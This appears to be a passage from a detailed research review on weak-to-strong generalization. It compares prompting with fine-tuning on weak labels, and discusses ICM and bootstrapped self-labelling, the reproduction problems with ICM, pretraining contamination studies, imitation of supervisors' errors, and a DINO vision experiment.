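Another test compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors were placed at random. Many-shot prompts worked substantially better with ICM's labels, so it matters which labels are wrong as well as how many. A weak supervisor's mistakes are neither random nor the strong model's own, so the accuracy of OpenAI's weak labels does not fully determine how useful they were in a prompt.

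The researchers also tried people as weak supervisors on the blog task. Five annotators labelled 48 training examples with 53.8% accuracy. A prompt with those labels did not elicit the model's full ability, while ICM reached about 80%, the same as with correct labels.

#### Problems reproducing ICM

Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing these results with the official code. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog task, accuracy reached about 65% and then fell to about 60%. They confirmed their settings with the ICM researchers and heard of similar problems from others. Stopping at the peak would not be a fair fix, because finding the peak requires correct labels.

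They also found two weaknesses in the original experiments. One was that, on TruthfulQA, the rule for resolving contradictions used information from the correct labels, so an obvious answer could reveal the labels of harder ones. This may have inflated ICM's score on this task.

The other weakness was a stray space at the end of the prompts. Llama's vocabulary usually attaches a space to the start of the next word, so text ending in a space tends to continue with a number. This made the model less likely to give the expected "True" or "False". Removing the space slightly improved zero-shot accuracy and helped random-label prompts more. A similar flaw could have made OpenAI's prompting baselines look weaker.

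#### Simpler ways to make labels

Shrivastava and colleagues got most of ICM's reported benefit from a simpler procedure called bootstrapping, which uses the model's answers from one round as examples in the next. They started with zero-shot answers, used eight of them in each prompt to get better answers, and then put 128 of those in the final prompts. When they also removed contradictions between rounds, the procedure recovered 83% to 100% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and many-shot prompting with correct labels.

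Liu and colleagues' method is similar but keeps only the labels the model is most confident about. With eight examples on the ordinary classification tasks, it beat prompts with correct labels by 6.6 points. The difference may come from how the examples were chosen rather than from the labels, because the method selected its examples by confidence, while the correctly labelled examples were a random sample.

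The starting examples still need to be relevant. On GSM8K, where Liu and colleagues had models write full solutions, Llama 3 8B scored 44.3% zero-shot. Jumbled worked solutions in the prompt lowered this to 25.9%, but four rounds of self-labelling raised it to 51.8%. When the worked solutions were unrelated to the question, accuracy began at 3.9% and never recovered.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why such methods work. It treats them as ways of finding the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the pretrained model. Preferring such answers limits overfitting, because a set of labels that conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining starts with a low probability and is therefore less likely to be chosen. OpenAI's confidence loss similarly relies on the student model's own predictions.

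If self-made labels can nearly match correct ones, beating a five-shot prompt is not a very demanding test of weak supervision. A self-labelled prompt would be a harder baseline and needs no supervisor. But Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their tasks were unusually favourable, because the correct answers were objective, the classes were roughly balanced, and no misleading pattern was easier for the model to detect than the correct one. They report significantly worse results in more realistic settings.

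### Prompting on preference data

The Alpaca results are the closest substitute for OpenAI's missing prompting baseline on reward modelling, since that task also involves predicting which of two replies people prefer. For Llama 3.1 70B, one example with an arbitrary label worked almost as well as several with correct labels. Prompting might therefore have worked well on OpenAI's preference data too, at least with a large student model.

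Such a prompt could have used a check from Shrivastava and colleagues, who asked the model whether reply A was better than reply B, then whether B was better than A, and accepted whichever statement the model rated as more likely. Only one statement could then be accepted, even if the model tended to answer "True" to both. Fine-tuning on zero-shot answers corrected in this way almost matched fine-tuning on about 2,000 correct Alpaca labels.

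The human training labels in Alpaca were also a weaker standard than the test labels, because one person labelled each training pair, while the test labels came from a majority vote of four. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels beat fine-tuning on these individual human labels. A comparison between a prompted model and one trained on ordinary preference labels could therefore favour the prompted model.

Fine-tuning on 30,000 correct Alpaca labels, however, scored about 10 points higher than fine-tuning on the smaller set, so people's preferences contain details that a short prompt does not bring out. If OpenAI's ceiling reward models learned such details from their training data, then before training the student lacked some of the knowledge needed to close the 90% of the gap that naive weak fine-tuning usually left.

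The ICM researchers also had a much stronger model, the Claude 4 Sonnet base model, produce preference labels for 5,000 pairs of replies. They trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train a chat assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on maths and coding. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the assistants, so the result partly depends on that model's preferences.

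## How the authors read the results, and whether the reading holds

Burns and colleagues think their prompting results are probably a worse guide to superhuman models than their fine-tuning results. Their argument, which they spread over several parts of the preprint, runs roughly like this:

1. For the largest models, a simple prompt can elicit the knowledge needed for many of the language tasks.
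2. The models probably met many of these tasks in some form during pretraining.
3. This exposure helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning.
4. A prompt asks a model to predict human text, while fine-tuning asks it to output what it knows.
5. Fine-tuning results are therefore the better guide to superhuman models, whose most important abilities may appear nowhere in human text.

Only the claim about easy elicitation comes directly from the prompting experiments. It is well supported for the seven language tasks as a group, but has no comparable result for reward modelling. Burns and colleagues conjecture that exposure favours prompting. In an appendix, they offer the contrast between predicting text and outputting knowledge as an intuition.

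### What the models may have seen in pretraining

Pretraining data could contain the test questions with their answers, practice at the same kind of task, or just human-written text with the necessary knowledge. Burns and colleagues use "pretraining leakage" broadly. They mention forum questions and slightly reworded tasks, and point out that a model can learn what human-level performance looks like from human text in general. A superhuman model might instead acquire some abilities without any text that demonstrates them, for example through reinforcement learning, and those abilities could be harder to elicit.

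The preprint reports no search of GPT-4's pretraining data, so the claim that these tasks leaked is plausible but unverified. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) makes the claim easier to believe, since it reports that newer base models reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

Inexact copies can also raise scores. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on data that included inexact versions of some test items. After ten epochs, Olmo-3-7B scored 69.4% on those items, compared with 52.5% when trained on clean data. On held-out test items, it scored 62.4%, compared with 51.0%, so the exposure improved its performance on the task in general. After five epochs, it had gained little or nothing from the exposure.

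Leakage would also inflate fine-tuning results, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that it could make their findings too optimistic overall. Their case for preferring fine-tuning depends on whether leakage helps prompting more than it helps fine-tuning.

### Does exposure help prompting more?

Burns and colleagues reason that a prompt should work especially well when the model assigns a high probability to the task appearing in text. A model trained on thousands of quiz questions followed by verdicts can continue another one with little help. Fine-tuning can teach the format itself, so earlier exposure to it should matter less.

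Testing this requires models that have met a task and models that have not, with both kinds prompted and both fine-tuned. If P is accuracy with a prompt and F is accuracy after fine-tuning, the conjecture predicts:

P(seen) − P(unseen) > F(seen) − F(unseen)

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) comes closest to such a test. It compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining or choosing pretraining data by its effect on benchmark scores. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models did much better when prompted. After the researchers fine-tuned every model on the same task-related data, the difference almost vanished.

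| Models compared | Test | Gap when prompted (points) | Gap after fine-tuning all models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer and older | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older, with and without added task training | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older, with and without added task training | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |

For the lower two rows, the researchers created the difference themselves by training some of the older models on task data for one epoch. That makes it much more likely that exposure to the task explains the newer models' lead.

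The conjecture predicts this pattern, but the exposure seems to have helped mainly with the answer format. On HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, newer models had no significant lead when the researchers compared how likely each answer was as a continuation. They led by 11 to 12 points when the prompt listed all the options and asked the model to pick one. The experiment therefore supports the conjecture when the exposure is practice with a kind of task. It doesn't test abilities that human text never demonstrates, which are the ones Burns and colleagues worry about.

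Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also fine-tuned much more heavily than OpenAI did. They used about 100,000 examples for MMLU and 600,000 for GSM8K, for three epochs, and none of the labels came from a weak supervisor. A shorter run on noisier labels might remove less of the advantage from exposure. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-2 on programming tasks. Large-scale fine-tuning removed the advantage of having seen test pairs in pretraining, but the advantage was visible without fine-tuning, or after fewer than five epochs on 500 examples. OpenAI's students trained on far more than 500 examples for a task like SciQ, but for at most two epochs.

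Some evidence goes against the conjecture. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), leaked test data helped Qwen2.5 models more after fine-tuning than before it. The models saw the test data early in a run of continued pretraining, and their advantage over clean models had mostly faded by the end of the run. Fine-tuning for the task then widened the advantage again, to more than 2 points in nearly every case and 4 points for the smallest model.

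The amount of leakage also matters. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) studied models that had seen a maths test set during pretraining. Fine-tuning on the separate training set did not change the test loss when the models had seen ten copies of the test set, but raised it when they had seen more, presumably by disturbing what they had memorised. An earlier study of the language model BERT, *Data Contamination* (2022), found that memorising test labels does not guarantee that a fine-tuned model will use them.

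The evidence against the conjecture comes from studies involving memorised test items, while the clearest support comes from a study involving practice with a kind of task. Burns and colleagues mostly describe practice, so the evidence tends to support their view. But none of these experiments fine-tuned a model on weak labels, the method whose results Burns and colleagues want to rely on.

### Predicting text and reporting knowledge

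Burns and colleagues argue in the appendix that few-shot prompting encourages a model to predict "some useful distribution of human text", while fine-tuning encourages it to output what it knows, however it came to know it. They give this as one reason for focusing on fine-tuning.

The difference between prompting and fine-tuning should show up where people are often wrong. Suppose a model has to judge the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains. A prompted base model predicts the verdict likely to follow in similar text, and because many people believe the claim, it may predict "true". Fine-tuning on correct labels penalises the model each time it repeats a popular mistake, which pushes it to use whatever else it has learned.

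When the labels are weak, however, a supervisor that marks a myth as true trains the student to affirm it. If the supervisors are human, the student is again trained to say what a person would say, so naive fine-tuning on weak labels has much the same problem as prompting.

Burns and colleagues call this risk "imitation saliency" and discuss it separately. A superhuman model pretrained on human text will probably be very good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones. The students in their experiments had no such practice at predicting smaller models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues accept that this may make weak fine-tuning look better today than it will later. Leakage may also make prompting look better than it is, and it is unclear which distortion is larger.

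The team tested an extreme case in which the weak supervisor was trivial to imitate. They ended every input with "I think this is correct. What do you think?", or the same text with "incorrect", to match the weak label. The student could then fit its training data just by copying a word. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with the naive loss, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss. Future supervisors would not put their answers in the input, but a model that can work out what they would say could imitate them almost as easily.

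In another experiment, the team found that a student's activations can contain better information than its answers show. They used correct labels to train linear probes on the activations of several models. Probes on the base model averaged 72% accuracy. Probes on a model already fine-tuned on weak labels averaged 78%, noticeably higher than that model's own answers. Fine-tuning on correct labels gave 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the activations. But training the probes required correct labels, which real supervisors of a superhuman model would lack.

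The claim that fine-tuning elicits knowledge the model already has therefore fits training on correct labels much better than naive training on weak labels. It also fits training with the confidence loss better than naive training, since that loss rewards the student's own answers, though the copying experiment shows how easily this can fail.

Predicting human text also doesn't always limit a model to human accuracy. With Shrivastava and colleagues' zero-shot prompt, a model guessed which of two blog posts a man wrote far more accurately than the human annotators in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* did. But bloggers often reveal their gender, so pretraining probably gave the model plenty of relevant evidence. The result is therefore weak evidence about prompting for abilities that no text demonstrates.

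### Weak supervision where prompting is impossible

Burns and colleagues also ran a small vision experiment, which they present as a proof of concept that weak supervision can elicit abilities never explicitly shown in pretraining. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were built on DINO models, which learn to represent images without labels. DINO models do not take written instructions, so nobody can prompt them to name what is in a picture.

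AlexNet labelled 40,000 images from the validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It was 56.6% accurate, so about 17,000 of those labels were wrong. The team froze each DINO model's weights, trained a linear probe on its representations, and tested the probe on another 10,000 images.

| DINO model | AlexNet | Probe trained on AlexNet's labels | Strong ceiling | PGR |
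|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Both DINO students clearly beat their supervisor, AlexNet, and leaked labels cannot explain the gain. The usual worry that the strong model might do as well without tuning does not apply here, because a DINO model cannot classify images without a probe. AlexNet is therefore the only baseline the students have to beat.

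The DINO experiment does not compare prompting with fine-tuning, so it cannot show that leakage helps one more than the other. Strictly speaking, it does not test fine-tuning, because the DINO weights never change.

It also leaves open how weak supervision would do when knowledge is hard to elicit. Latent knowledge, meaning knowledge that nobody ever demonstrated, can still be easy to elicit. A linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers, reached 74.9% on the larger model when trained on correct labels, so the model's representations must already have separated the image classes quite well. A superhuman model might not separate safe code from dangerous code as clearly in its representations.

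### The case that the tasks were too easy

Burns and colleagues trust the prompting results less because prompting succeeds with the largest models. A critic could instead doubt the tasks, and therefore the fine-tuning results too, because success at eliciting easily elicited knowledge is weak evidence about harder cases.

Burns and colleagues would probably answer that training on weak labels helped the smaller students more than prompts could, and that it generally did so for the largest students too when it included the confidence loss.

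The smaller students are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may mostly have learned the task and its format from the labels. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pretraining compute before any task training, but at about 5.6 × 10²⁰, some 23 times less, after training on 64,000 task examples. Many small models that looked incapable when prompted had evidently just not been prepared for the test.

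The size trend on the language tasks also supports the critic's argument. PGR was highest for the largest students, and prompting also worked best on those. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a related pattern within single models. They took 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B, and trained a linear head on each using preference labels from a 1-billion-parameter model of the same family. Students from the earliest checkpoints did not beat their supervisors. Later ones did, though the improvement eventually levelled off. Students did better when a linear probe could already read the answers from the checkpoint, and in one set of runs probe accuracy explained about 90% of the variation. Weak supervision therefore seems to work best when the student's knowledge is already easy to extract.

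The confidence loss is a better answer to the critic because it beat prompting at the model sizes where prompting was strongest, so five examples in the prompt had evidently not drawn out everything the largest models knew. But the loss only works if the student is mostly right after a little training, so its success on these tasks is no reason to expect it to work where the student's first guesses are bad.

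Other elicitation methods do perform worse on harder tasks. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual datasets are too easy, partly because nothing in them stands out to a model more than the truth does. They also tested a dataset of political statements, in which political leaning stands out more. Each statement had a label for factual accuracy and an unrelated label for political leaning, and the prompt specified which one the model should judge. With Llama 3.1 8B, most methods picked up political leaning even when the prompt specified accuracy.

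Canavan and colleagues tried prompts and linear probes, and no method did reliably well on any of their challenges. They did not try fine-tuning on weak labels. This might help by showing the model which property to predict, or make things worse if the supervisor's mistakes also correlate with political leaning. Results from OpenAI's seven prompted tasks can't settle this, because the prompts already worked well on many of them.

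### The test that is still missing

Burns and colleagues wrote that they hoped to test their conjecture, and listed it as future work along with improving the setup. Three years later, nobody seems to have published a direct test.

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) provide the best indirect support for treating fine-tuned results as the better guide. They ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks, including SciQ and Social IQa, first with zero-shot prompts and then after fine-tuning each model for each benchmark. Fine-tuning raised the average agreement between benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, measured by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. A model's rank on one benchmark was thus a better guide to its rank on the others when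 the models were fine-tuned first.

That is encouraging for OpenAI's position, but Zhang and colleagues compared models with one another, on ordinary benchmarks and without weak supervisors. Fine-tuned scores are also unstable. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that, on reasoning tasks, the same base model can score very differently depending on which training dataset researchers choose.

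Recent work on pretraining's role in weak-to-strong generalization does not fill this gap. Yao and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining, not whether the pretraining data included the task, and reported no prompting comparison. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) prove that weak supervision can elicit pretrained knowledge from a two-layer network while preserving the network's other abilities. They tested the theory on synthetic data, in a setting with no obvious equivalent of a prompt.

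A direct test would need two strong models that differ only in whether their pretraining data included material resembling the task. Researchers would prompt both models and fine-tune both on the same weak labels. Contamination studies already do part of this. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) describes adding altered test data to continued pretraining and then fine-tuning, but its zero-shot baseline uses only the uncontaminated model. Researchers could come close to the direct test by also prompting the contaminated models and replacing the correct labels with a weak supervisor's. The test might not need a model the size of GPT-4, since Sang and colleagues found that prompting and weak fine-tuning nearly tied on SciQ with a 7-billion-parameter model.
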